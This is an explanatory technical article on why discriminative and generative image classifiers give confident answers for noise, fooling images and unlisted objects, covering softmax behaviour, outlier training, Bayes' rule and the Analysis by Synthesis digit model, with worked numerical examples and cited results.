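# Generative, discriminative and Bayesian classifiers on images that contain none of the known classes

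## What a classifier is asked when no known object is in the image

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten classes, 0 to 9, and for every image it outputs ten probabilities that sum to 100%. A patch of random grey pixels contains no digit, but the classifier cannot output "no digit", so it has to divide the 100% among the ten digits. It may give each digit 10%, or it may give 95% to the digit 8 and share the remaining 5% among the others.

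The classes on the list are the *candidate classes*, and the patch of noise is an *image with no candidate class* because it shows no object from any of them. For such an image, how much better one class fits than another is a separate question from whether any class fits at all. The difference hardly matters in ordinary use. If every image contains exactly one digit, some class always fits, and the classifier only has to pick the best of the ten.

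Much of the research on this problem uses two small collections of labelled images. MNIST has 60,000 handwritten digits for training a classifier and 10,000 for testing it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes that include frogs, ships and trucks.

### Discriminative and generative classifiers

Write x for the image and y for the class. A *discriminative classifier* maps the image directly to class probabilities p(y|x), the probability of class y given image x. A neural network of this kind first computes one score for each class, the *logit*. The *softmax* function then exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs add up to 1:

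p(y|x) = exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit of class k.

Suppose a classifier has only three candidate classes, the digits 7, 1 and 3. If their logits for an image are 5, 3 and 0, the exponentials are 148.4, 20.1 and 1, and the probabilities are 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. The largest probability, 87.6%, is the classifier's *confidence*.

A *generative classifier* works in the opposite direction. As Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, describe it, the model estimates how likely the image is under each class and picks the class under which it is likeliest. The quantity it estimates is p(x|y), the *class-conditional likelihood*, which is the probability density that the model gives image x if its class is y. Bayes' rule turns these likelihoods into class probabilities, as Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018),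 in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, do for digits:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) = Σ_k p(x|k) p(k).

Here p(y) is the prior, the share of images that belong to class y. The result p(y|x) is the *class posterior*. The denominator p(x) is the *image likelihood*, the density that the model assigns to the image regardless of its class.

Densities of whole images are extremely large or small numbers, so researchers work with their natural logarithms, measured in nats. A difference of one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.72 in density. Suppose the log-likelihoods of an image under 7, 1 and 3 are −100, −102 and −105 nats, and the three digits are equally common. The image's density under 7 is then about 7 times its density under 1 and about 148 times its density under 3. Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%, the same figures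 as before, because with equal priors it is a softmax over log-likelihoods, and a softmax depends only on the differences between its inputs.

If all three log-likelihoods fall by 800 nats, to −900, −902 and −905, every class fits the image far worse. The class posterior does not change, but the logarithm of the image likelihood falls from about −101 to about −901. A generative classifier therefore computes information about overall fit, but dividing by p(x) removes it from the class probabilities. Mackowiak and colleagues count the undivided likelihoods as an advantage of the generative approach. Because these likelihoods need not sum to 1, they can show whether a decision is uncertain because the image agrees with both of two classes or with neither. This helps only if someone checks the likelihoods as well as the posterior, and only to the extent that the likelihoods reliably indicate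 what the image contains.

Researchers use "generative" and "discriminative" more loosely than these definitions suggest. In *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024) found that the terms sometimes describe a model's purpose and sometimes the algorithm it runs. The statistical sense, which depends on the distribution a model represents, is the one that matters for Bayes' rule.

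### Images with no candidate class

Noise is the simplest case, followed closely by blank frames. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) assembled 17 kinds of simple synthetic test image, including plain black, white and grey ones, and said that a faulty or covered camera could produce such inputs.

*Fooling images* are images that people cannot recognise but that a classifier labels with high confidence. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) made them widely known. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte note in *Controversial stimuli* (2019) that they are also called "rubbish class examples" and "distal adversarials". Unlike "noise", the term depends on the classifier as well as the image, since a pattern that fools one network may be labelled with low confidence by another.

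An unfamiliar object is a harder case, because something recognisable is there. The standard list of classes for photographs, ImageNet-1K, has 1,000 entries. It includes the sea lion but not the northern elephant seal, and the bagel but not the doughnut. Bitterwolf and colleagues collected 5,879 photographs of 64 unlisted kinds of thing and checked each one by eye for listed objects. The checking was necessary because, when they inspected 400 random images from each of the test sets then in common use, more than half of the images in three of the sets contained a listed object. One photograph of a flying fox had oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet class, so a network that confidently recognised the oranges was penalised.

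Blends mix two real images, such as a 3 and a 7, in varying proportions. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models (2019)* says that a decent generative model should, at minimum, give the halfway mixtures a low likelihood, marking them as a "non-image". But blends are a borderline case, because a person who sees a faint 3 over a faint 7 might reasonably answer that both digits are there.

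Camera traps produce empty scenes unintentionally. They photograph wild animals when a sensor detects movement, and *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization (2024)* describes false triggers, which produce pictures with no animal, as a common problem. These pictures can have the same location, camera and lighting as pictures with animals, so an image with no candidate class does not necessarily look unusual.

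Researchers often call all these cases *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning that the image comes from a different source than the training images. The term also covers images that do contain a known object: a smeared 7, a familiar street at night, or an adversarial example, which is typically an image of a known object altered slightly to make the classifier choose a wrong class. These images have a correct answer among the known classes, and the classifier's task is to find it. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition (2024)* treats unknown classes and changes in appearance as separate axes. A bicycle is a "semantic shift" for a system with no bicycle class. Using the same system at night is a "covariate shift", because the categories are familiar but the images look different. *ImageNet-OOD (2023)* makes the same distinction, based on whether the change preserves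 the label.

Some authors use the term OOD only for inputs whose true class is not on the list, as Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) do in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. This definition fits the elephant seal better than it fits noise, which has no true class. Bitterwolf and colleagues instead require that the image contain no listed object, "not even in the background", which covers both the seal and noise.

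An ambiguous image belongs to neither group. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity (2022)* sorts difficult inputs into ambiguous, corrupted, adversarial and invalid ones, and counts the ambiguous ones as in-distribution. Of these four types, only invalid inputs, such as a picture of clothing given to a digit classifier, have no candidate class.

### Three answers that might count as right

According to an appendix to *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples (2014)*, what a classifier should output for an image containing none of the known classes depends on the form of its output. If it outputs one set of probabilities over the candidate classes, they should, on this view, be nearly equal, which for digits means about 10% each. Schott and colleagues built this behaviour into their digit classifier, reasoning that people would report a uniform distribution for unrecognisable images.

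If the classifier has a separate yes-or-no output for each class, every output should be near zero. These outputs usually use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which converts each logit z independently. Lowering the logits in the three-class example from 5, 3 and 0 to −5, −7 and −10 leaves the softmax outputs at 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%, but reduces the sigmoid outputs from 99%, 95% and 50% to less than 1% each. Golan and colleagues gave all their digit classifiers sigmoid outputs because a person may see more than one digit in an image, or none.

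The last option is for the classifier to refuse to choose a class. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) defines a classifier that can refuse as a function that returns either a class or a special symbol, ∅, for "rejected". The decision to reject can come from a filter in front of the classifier, a test on its output, or a component of the same model. An extra class for rubbish is an example of the third. *PARDINUS* (2023) describes its use for camera traps, where a model for N species gets one more class for pictures without an animal. *Cautious Deep Learning* (2018) instead uses a classifier that returns a set of labels, which may be empty.

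The table compares the ideal answers for a digit classifier.

| What the image shows | Probabilities that sum to 100% | Separate probability that each digit is present | Classifier that can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 7 | 7: near 100% | 7: near 100%; others near 0% | "7" |
| One digit, either a 3 or a 7 | 3: 50%; 7: 50% | 3: 50%; 7: 50%; others near 0% | Refusal, or a guess |
| One digit, so smudged that it could be any | 10% each | 10% each | Refusal |
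| No digit | 10% each | Near 0% each | Refusal |

A uniform output is ambiguous, which is easiest to see with two classes. If a classifier distinguishes only 3s from 7s, its ideal output is 50% for each class both for a sloppy digit that could be either and for a patch of noise. The output alone therefore can't distinguish "either a 3 or a 7" from "no digit at all". The same happens with ten classes when a digit is so smudged that it could be any of them. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) explains more generally that a flat posterior can come from an ordinary input in a region where classes overlap or from an input far from the training data, and that the posterior does not reveal which. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related objection, arguing that the whole family of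 detectors that rely on a classifier's uncertainty conflates high uncertainty with being out-of-distribution.

In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) address the confusion by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. *Label uncertainty* (also "aleatoric") is about which label is right, and more training data does not remove it. *Parameter uncertainty* (also "epistemic") is about the model's weights, and more data would reduce it. To separate the two in experiments, they added digits with several plausible labels to MNIST and compared this collection with pictures of clothing. They also point out that label uncertainty is meaningful only for images that the source of the training data could produce. By definition, p(y|x) is p(x,y) divided by p(x), which is undefined when p(x) is zero. On that reasoning, assigning 10% to each digit is a sensible convention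 for noise, but it does not mean that each digit has a real 10% chance of being the right label.

Separate presence probabilities distinguish noise from a sloppy digit, since noise gets near zero for every class and the sloppy digit gets 50% for two. But two outputs of 50% do not show whether exactly one of those digits is present or whether both or neither might be.

A refusal to answer doesn't show why the classifier refused unless the classifier is designed to give a reason. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, for regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between image and class, from *novelty rejection*, for inputs too unlike the training examples. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal (2024)* adds a rule that manages the risk of error by withholding an answer whenever answering would push accuracy below a set level, whether the image is ambiguous or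 novel. Of these, novelty rejection comes closest to testing whether any class fits, but it measures how unfamiliar an image is, and an empty forest scene may be familiar.

In practice, a classifier usually refuses to label an image when a score, such as its confidence or the image likelihood, falls below a threshold. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) explains that the AUROC can be read as a probability. For out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, it is the chance that a detector scores a random OOD image as more unusual than a random ordinary one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a classifier that gave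 95% confidence to every patch of noise and 99% to every real digit would have a perfect AUROC.

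## How discriminative classifiers become confident about nothing

A discriminative classifier learns the differences between its candidate classes from labelled images. Training usually adjusts the network's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y|x), where y is the image's correct class. The loss falls when the logit of the correct class rises relative to the others, so it is small once the boundaries between classes separate the training images by a wide margin. It does not depend on the network's outputs for images outside the training set.

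An MNIST image has 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey, which allows about 10^1888 possible images, and hardly any of them look like digits. A classifier trained on MNIST still assigns every possible image to a digit class. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the regions assigned to each class as typically open. The region for 3s contains the training 3s but extends far beyond them, so an image can lie inside it, far from any boundary, without resembling a 3.

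*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) explains the overconfidence with conditional probability. A softmax classifier outputs the probability of each class given that the image comes from the same source as the training images. Suppose a strange image has a 10% chance of coming from that source, and a 9% chance of both coming from it and being an 8. If it does come from that source, the probability that it is an 8 is 0.09/0.10, or 90%. The classifier outputs this 90%, but has no output for the 10% chance that the image comes from that source.

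### Noise and fooling images

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured the effect on an MNIST classifier with three layers of 256 units. Its average confidence was 91% on Gaussian noise, in which each pixel is a random draw from a bell curve, and 86% on real digits that it misclassified. They attributed this to the softmax, whose exponentials turn small differences between logits into large differences in probability. Even so, confidence separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because it was usually even higher on the digits.

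The 91% figure depends on the network and the noise. The same classifier's confidence averaged 83% on uniform noise. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) tested other networks on smoothed noise and found an average confidence of 46% for MNIST and 83% for CIFAR-10.

Random noise is a mild test because it is not designed to raise a classifier's confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that a classifier would label with high confidence. They used an evolutionary algorithm that stored the highest-scoring image found so far for each class. At each step it randomly altered a stored image, and the new image replaced the stored image of any class for which it scored higher. One version changed pixels independently, starting from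 noise. Another changed a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repetitive patterns.

Within 200 generations, both versions produced images that did not look like digits but that an MNIST classifier labelled with a median confidence of 99.99%. High confidence was harder to reach on ImageNet, where the classifier was AlexNet, a 2012 network that is weak by current standards. After 20,000 generations of independent pixel changes, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, although the images for 45 classes reached at least 99%. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

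Many of the patterned images contain a feature of the class but not the object itself. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the search only had to find features that distinguish a class from the others, not everything that makes up a typical example. Some of these features are common to several networks. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, they gave the same top label to about 64% of the images evolved against one of them, compared with about 20% for two networks of different design.

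Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model of the joint density p(x,y) might be harder to fool, because it could discount a confident label when p(x) was low. They could not test this on ImageNet with the generative models of the time.

### Why confidence grows with distance

A search can show that confident errors exist for a particular network, but Hein and colleagues proved that they exist for nearly every network in a large family. These networks use ReLUs, which output max(0, t) for an input t, or close variants, along with standard linear, convolutional and pooling layers. Their proof has four steps.

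1. For any input, each ReLU either passes its value on or outputs zero. As long as the pattern of active units stays the same, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. The patterns divide the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and inside a region the logit of class k is z_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The points αx lie on a straight ray from the origin. Every region is convex, so a ray that leaves one cannot return to it. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one of them for good.
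3. In that last region, the difference between the logits of classes k and j is α(v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j). If k is the class with the steepest slope along the ray, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α.
4. The softmax gives class k the probability 1/(1 + Σ exp(−lead over j)), where the sum runs over the other classes j. As the leads grow, the exponentials shrink to zero and the probability tends to 1.

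The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes v_k in the same region. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. The theorem holds for almost any direction, except along rays where two classes tie exactly.

Even a linear classifier with two classes shows the effect. Suppose it reduces each image to two measurements, a and b, and uses a as the logit for the digit 3 and b as the logit for the digit 7. The training 3s cluster around (4, 1) and the training 7s around (1, 4).

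| Input (a, b) | Lead of 3 over 7 | Confidence in 3 |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1), the centre of the training 3s | 3 | 95.3% |
| (5, 4) | 1 | 73.1% |
| (50, 40) | 10 | 99.995% |
| (500, 400) | 100 | Practically 100% |

The point (50, 40) is about 14 times as far from either cluster as the clusters are from each other, yet the classifier is more confident there than in the middle of the 3s it was trained on. It gives each class a probability of 50% only when a = b.

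Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so real images cannot be scaled up without limit, and the theorem does not guarantee high confidence on them. Hein and colleagues tested the effect by multiplying images of uniform noise by α until a network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. When they projected the enlarged images back into the permitted range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of them, depending on the training set, still received more than 95% confidence.

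Some simple corrections fail for the same reason. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, only postpones the effect. After division by 10, the lead at (500, 400) is still 10. Refusing to answer when confidence is low does not help, because confidence is high on these images.

The softmax alone does not explain why a classifier is confident on images that contain none of the known classes. Hein and colleagues compared ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training image x_l. Each term shrinks as x moves away from x_l, so far from all the training images every logit is near zero, and the same softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities.

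### Training on outliers

The direct fix is to include *outliers*, images that contain none of the known classes, in the training data. One method gives each outlier a target probability of 1/K for each of the K classes. Another adds a reject class with its own logit and labels the outliers as that class.

A flat target keeps the same classes and pushes their logits together near the outliers. For confidence to stay low further out, at least two classes would have to tie for the steepest slope in every outer region, and training on nearby outliers does not enforce that. A reject class only needs its own logit to have the steepest slope in those regions, but training on outliers from one side of the data can leave the classifier overconfident on the other side. In the example above, the reject logit might be a + b − 6. At (4, 1), the logits of 3, 7 and "reject" are then 4, 1 and −1, and the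 classifier still gives about 95% to the 3. At (50, 40) they are 50, 40 and 84, so nearly all the probability goes to "reject". But at (−50, −40) they are −50, −40 and −96, and the classifier answers 7 with 99.995% confidence.

Vernekar and colleagues found the corresponding pattern in a two-dimensional experiment with two clusters of training points. When the outliers closely surrounded the clusters, the flat-target classifier was still highly confident at many distant points, while the classifier with a reject class rejected them. Both methods worked when the outliers were spread over the whole test area. They could not prove that a reject class always closes the outer regions.

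An image has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, too many for anyone to spread outliers evenly over the space. Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give all ten classes equal probability on smoothed noise. Its average confidence on such noise fell from 82.5% to 10.0%, the minimum for ten classes. On CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs with 100 other classes, it barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.1%. Searching near each noise image for a more confidently classified one still raised the average to 98.5%. Adding this search to the training lowered that figure to 11.2%, but average confidence on CIFAR-100 was 76.4%, the same as before any training on noise.

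Real photographs make better outliers. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) took outliers from large collections of varied photographs and tested on other kinds of image. Training classifiers to give every class equal probability on the outliers raised the average AUROC from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 66.5% to 90.6% for Places365, a collection of scenes. The outliers did not have to resemble the test images, since photographs also helped a classifier of house numbers detect emojis.

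Hendrycks and colleagues found a reject class less competitive than a flat target. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained both with the same network design, schedule and outlier photographs, and found only small differences on average. Their measure starts from a threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of ordinary test images, and counts the share of OOD images that it accepts as well. The results for CIFAR-10 classifiers were:

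| OOD images | Ordinary training | Flat target | Reject class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 17.5% | 0% | 0% |
| House numbers | 47.9% | 9.6% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 60.4% | 54.1% | 72.0% |

The last column uses the probability of the reject class as the score. When the score was instead the largest probability among the ordinary classes, the same network accepted 55.2% of the CIFAR-100 photographs. With either score, outlier training nearly eliminated the acceptance of noise but did little to reduce the acceptance of photographs of similar things outside the known classes. Both methods implicitly estimate whether an image comes from the ordinary source or from the chosen outliers, so they depend on how those two collections differ.

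A network trained on example outliers can learn to distinguish them by features that have little to do with whether a known class is present. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noise-distorted images as training outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the statistical pattern of the noise but got no better at detecting new kinds of outlier. More varied outliers helped up to a point. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers taken from CIFAR-100, increasing the number of outlier classes from 10 to 30 raised a precision-based detection score from 78.5% to 85.1%, but using 50 classes raised it only to 85.3%.

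Nguyen and colleagues put their fooling images in an extra class and retrained the networks. On MNIST, evolution still produced new images that fooled each retrained network through 15 rounds, even when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, one round of retraining reduced the median confidence in evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put in the extra class 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same kind of pattern generator. It had learned to detect the generator's style as well as, or instead of, the absence of an object.

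Guaranteeing low confidence without covering image space with outliers requires changing the model itself. One option is to average over uncertain weights. *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) instead combines a classifier with simple density models of ordinary images and outliers. As an image moves away from the training data, the outlier density dominates, and the probability assigned to each of the K classes provably approaches 1/K. The method can also certify that confidence stays low throughout a neighbourhood of a noise image. When Meinke and Hein searched such neighbourhoods for confident images, every other method they compared failed on at least one dataset.

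### Current classifiers and "none of these"

As of late 2026, developers can train classifiers to detect ordinary random noise, but unlisted objects that resemble listed ones still often pass as listed. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) measured this with 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set whose objects belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a fish originally labelled as an electric ray. They paired eight classifiers with 21 detection scores and set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. The best pairing, built on the 6.7-billion-parameter network DINOv3, accepted 64.4% of the 655 photographs as listed. For ResNet-50, a much older and smaller network, the best score accepted 80.2%.

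These photographs are unusually hard because people had mistaken each of them for a listed object. EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers, accepted 65.0% of them but only 16.9% of the photographs that Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein had collected. The harder set also leaves out images without an identifiable object, so its results do not extend to noise or empty scenes.

Vision-language models such as CLIP make it easy to add alternatives to the list. They turn the image and each class name into vectors and apply a softmax to the similarities, so a new class needs only a name. With the 1,000 ImageNet names alone, the best model that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested accepted 71.8% of the unlisted objects. They then added about 19,600 names of near relatives of the listed classes, generated by a language model. They scored each image by the share of its total similarity that fell on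 the listed names, and the best acceptance rate dropped to 51.3%. With the 522 correct names of the unlisted objects, it was 6.0%, but a deployed system would not have those names in advance.

This improvement comes from better comparisons. The model rejects the Denison barb when "Denison barb" fits better than "electric ray", without checking whether any listed class fits well enough. It can therefore still assign an object whose name is on neither list to the nearest listed name. The vectors also have to be informative about the images being classified. *ICONIC-444* (2026) found that CLIP-based detectors generally did worse than specialised ones on industrial images of a kind rare on the public web.

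Vision-language models that answer questions in words can choose "none of these" or "unknown" if the question offers it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested seven open models with an "unknown" option. On images heavily degraded with noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" in 81% of cases and Gemma-3-12B in 78%, but none of the other five exceeded 16%. With no image, InternVL3-8B chose it in 11% of cases and the other six never did. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) removed the right answer from the options in video questions. This hardly lowered the confidence of six models, which gave little probability to "none of the above" and chose the most plausible wrong option.

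The form of the question also affects how often a model declines to answer. On one group of unanswerable questions in *VisionTrap* (2025), GPT-4o declined 57.1% of the time when the question came with answer options and 89.2% when it did not. But a model can refuse more often without getting better at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Without options, the open model LLaVA switched from answering everything to answering nothing.

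*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) tested for that separation directly, using 1,404 pairs of physics videos in which one change makes the outcome impossible to determine. The best of 16 models scored 0.292 on a measure that requires both correct answers and appropriate refusals. Yet a linear classifier could predict from the models' internal activations whether a question was answerable, with an AUROC of up to 91%, and altering the activations along one direction could induce or suppress refusals. The objects in these videos are visible and only the outcome is unknown, so the result does not transfer directly to images that contain none of the candidate classes. It suggests, however, that a model's activations can contain information about answerability that its answers don't reflect.

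## How a generative classifier turns poor fits into a confident answer

A generative classifier models what the images of each class look like, so it seems better equipped than a discriminative one for images that belong to none of the known classes. Schott and colleagues hoped that a model that had learned what buses look like could check whether an image it labels "bus" has the features of a bus. But a classifier normally takes its answer and its confidence from the class posterior p(y|x), and dividing by p(x) removes the information about how well the image fits the classes overall, as the example with the digits 7, 1 and 3 showed.

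For any two classes a and b, p(x) cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

p(a|x) / p(b|x) = [p(x|a) / p(x|b)] × [p(a) / p(b)]

The ratio of class a's probability to class b's is how many times better a fits the image than b, multiplied by how many times more common a is. Because the class probabilities sum to 1, these ratios determine all of them.

The classifier becomes confident when one class fits an image less badly than the rest, and a very small advantage per pixel is enough. If all ten digits fit a patch of noise equally badly, each gets 10%, so the cancellation alone does not make the classifier confident.

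### A point that neither class would produce

The effect appears even with a single measurement x and two equally common classes. Values in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for class A and on 1 for class B. The classifier receives x = 10, which is nine standard deviations above the centre of B and eleven above the centre of A. Class B would produce a value this high about once in 10^19 draws.

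The two densities at x = 10 are

p(10|B) = exp(−9²/2) / √(2π) ≈ 1.0 × 10^−18

p(10|A) = exp(−11²/2) / √(2π) ≈ 2.1 × 10^−27

Both are tiny, but the density under B is about 485 million times the density under A. The logarithm of this ratio, the log-odds, has a simple form:

[(x + 1)² − (x − 1)²] / 2 = 2x

At x = 10 the log-odds are 20 nats, so the posterior probability of B is 1 / (1 + exp(−20)), or about 1 − 2 × 10^−9.

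| x | Density under B | Log-odds of B over A | Posterior probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, halfway between the centres | 0.24 | 0 | 50% |
| 1, the centre of B | 0.40 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 0.054 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10^−18 | 20 | 99.9999998% |

The classifier is less confident at the centre of B than at a point that B practically never produces. A discriminative classifier with 2x as its logit would give the same probabilities. The generative classifier also computes the density of 10^−18, but dividing by p(x) discards it.

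A generative classifier's answer for a strange input depends on the assumed shape of the tails, where it has few or no training examples to correct a wrong assumption. If the standard deviation of A is 2 instead of 1, the log density under A at x = 10 exceeds that under B by about 25 nats. The classifier then answers A with near-certainty, although 10 is closer to the centre of B. Far enough away in either direction, the wider class has the higher density. With Cauchy curves of equal width, whose tails shrink much more slowly, the confidence fades with distance, from 60% for B at x = 10 to 51% at x = 100.

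### Small differences over thousands of values

Small differences in fit between classes can produce a confident label, even for an image that is not many standard deviations from any class. Many generative models calculate an image's log-likelihood as a sum with one term for each value in the image, so these differences add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. If the frog class fits each value better than the ship class by 0.01 nats, a density ratio of only 1.01, the total advantage is about 31 nats, which gives odds of about 20 trillion to 1 in favour of "frog". On an MNIST image, with 784 values, the same advantage per value adds up to 7.8 nats and a probability of 99.96%.

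The classifier can give a confident answer even when the differences do not all favour the same class. If they vary independently around zero with a typical size of 0.1 nats, their sum has a typical size of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5 nats, which means odds of about 250 to 1. The posterior is nearly even only if the best-fitting classes differ by at most a few nats in total.

Ethan Fetaya and colleagues calculated how large a gap near-certainty requires in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*. With C equally common classes, the top class has a probability of at least 1 − δ if its log-likelihood exceeds every other by

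log C + log((1 − δ) / δ)

For ten classes and δ = 0.00001, they give this gap as "about 6" in base-10 logarithms, which is about 14 nats. Their most accurate CIFAR-10 model had an average negative log-likelihood of 3.53 bits per value, or roughly 7,500 nats per image, so a gap of 14 nats is about 0.2% of the total.

They then computed the log-likelihood of each real test image under the correct class and under the most probable wrong class. The two values differed by much less than log-likelihoods ordinarily vary from image to image. A model can therefore be almost certain that a photograph shows a frog and still give it a likelihood under the ship class that is normal for a real photograph.

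Standard training does little to make this small gap reliable. Maximum-likelihood training minimises −log p(x,y), which splits into two parts:

−log p(x,y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

A model that ignores the class and gives each of ten classes 10% loses only 2.3 nats on the class term, while the other term is in the thousands. When Fetaya and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on the unweighted sum of the two terms, it classified only 56.8% of test images correctly. Giving the class term more weight raised accuracy to 83.2% but made the likelihood slightly worse.

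Fetaya and colleagues showed how much of the likelihood depends on things other than the class by replacing the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey patches from CIFAR-10 photographs. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%, but the negative log-likelihood rose from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per value. Most of the likelihood now came from the background, while the posterior still depended on the small part of it that distinguished one digit from another.

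Better image models have made generative classifiers more accurate, but the classifiers still depend on small gaps between class likelihoods. *Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) reported a model that reached 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the 95.4% of a comparable discriminative network, with better likelihoods than earlier generative classifiers. But a search for small pixel changes that would alter its answer made the model misclassify all 216 images in a sample. This shows that small changes to an image can reverse the differences between classes even when the image model is accurate. The images all contained a known object, so the result does not measure confidence on images without one.

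In *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification* (2020), Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues tested normalizing flows, generative models that compute exact likelihoods by transforming an image reversibly into a simpler set of numbers. They measured the entropy of the posterior class probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images and on unfamiliar images, which were ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. A good classifier's entropy should be higher on the unfamiliar images, because none of the candidate classes is correct.

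| Training | Error on CIFAR-10 | Rise in entropy on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Generative, ordinary maximum likelihood | 61.8% | 0.12 |
| Generative, with the class centres held apart | 40.0% | 0.02 |
| Generative, with extra weight on the class | 10.3% | 0.61 |
| The same kind of network, trained only on the class | 8.7% | 0.49 |
| Discriminative ResNet | 6.5% | 0.34 |

The purely generative classifiers were almost as certain about the unfamiliar photographs as about familiar ones. Ardizzone and colleagues explain that ordinary training pulls each image towards the centre of its own class but does not push it away from the other centres, so the centres tend to collapse together. Modelling the images did help when they combined it with a strong class term, and this combination produced the largest rise in uncertainty.

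The test provides only limited evidence about how these models handle objects outside the known classes, for two reasons. The purely generative models classified even ordinary images poorly, so their probabilities may have been unreliable on all images. ImageNet also includes many photographs of dogs, frogs and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes, so a confident answer on those can be correct.

### Analysis by Synthesis and its offset

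Schott and colleagues built a generative digit classifier that changes the last step of Bayes' rule to avoid confident answers when every class fits badly. Their model, Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), classifies an image by trying to reproduce it. It uses variational autoencoders (VAEs). Each VAE has two neural networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (the latent code) and a decoder that turns a code back into an image.

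1. During training, each of the ten digits gets its own VAE, which sees only images of that digit. The latent codes have eight numbers.
2. For a test image, the model searches the codes of each VAE for the one that best reproduces the image. It tries 8,000 random codes and then improves the best of them with 50 steps of gradient descent. It does not use the encoder here, because a small adversarial change to the image could mislead that network.
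3. The best code gives each digit y a score l_y, which approximates a lower bound on the image's log-likelihood under that digit. The score falls as the squared difference between the image and its reproduction grows. It also falls as the code moves away from zero, where typical codes lie.
4. The model multiplies each score by a constant α, exponentiates it, adds a small offset η, and divides by the sum over all ten digits:

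p(y|x) = (exp(α l_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(α l_c) + η)

Without the offset η, the last step would be an ordinary softmax. All ten VAEs would reproduce a patch of noise poorly, but one would do slightly better than the others, and its digit could receive nearly all the probability. Schott and colleagues added η to prevent this. When even the largest exp(α l_y) is small compared with η, all ten numerators are close to η and every digit gets about 10%.

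They set η so that the median confidence on clean test digits was 90%, and fitted α to minimise the cross-entropy loss. This gave α = 440 and η = 0.000039. Neither choice required examples of unrecognisable images.

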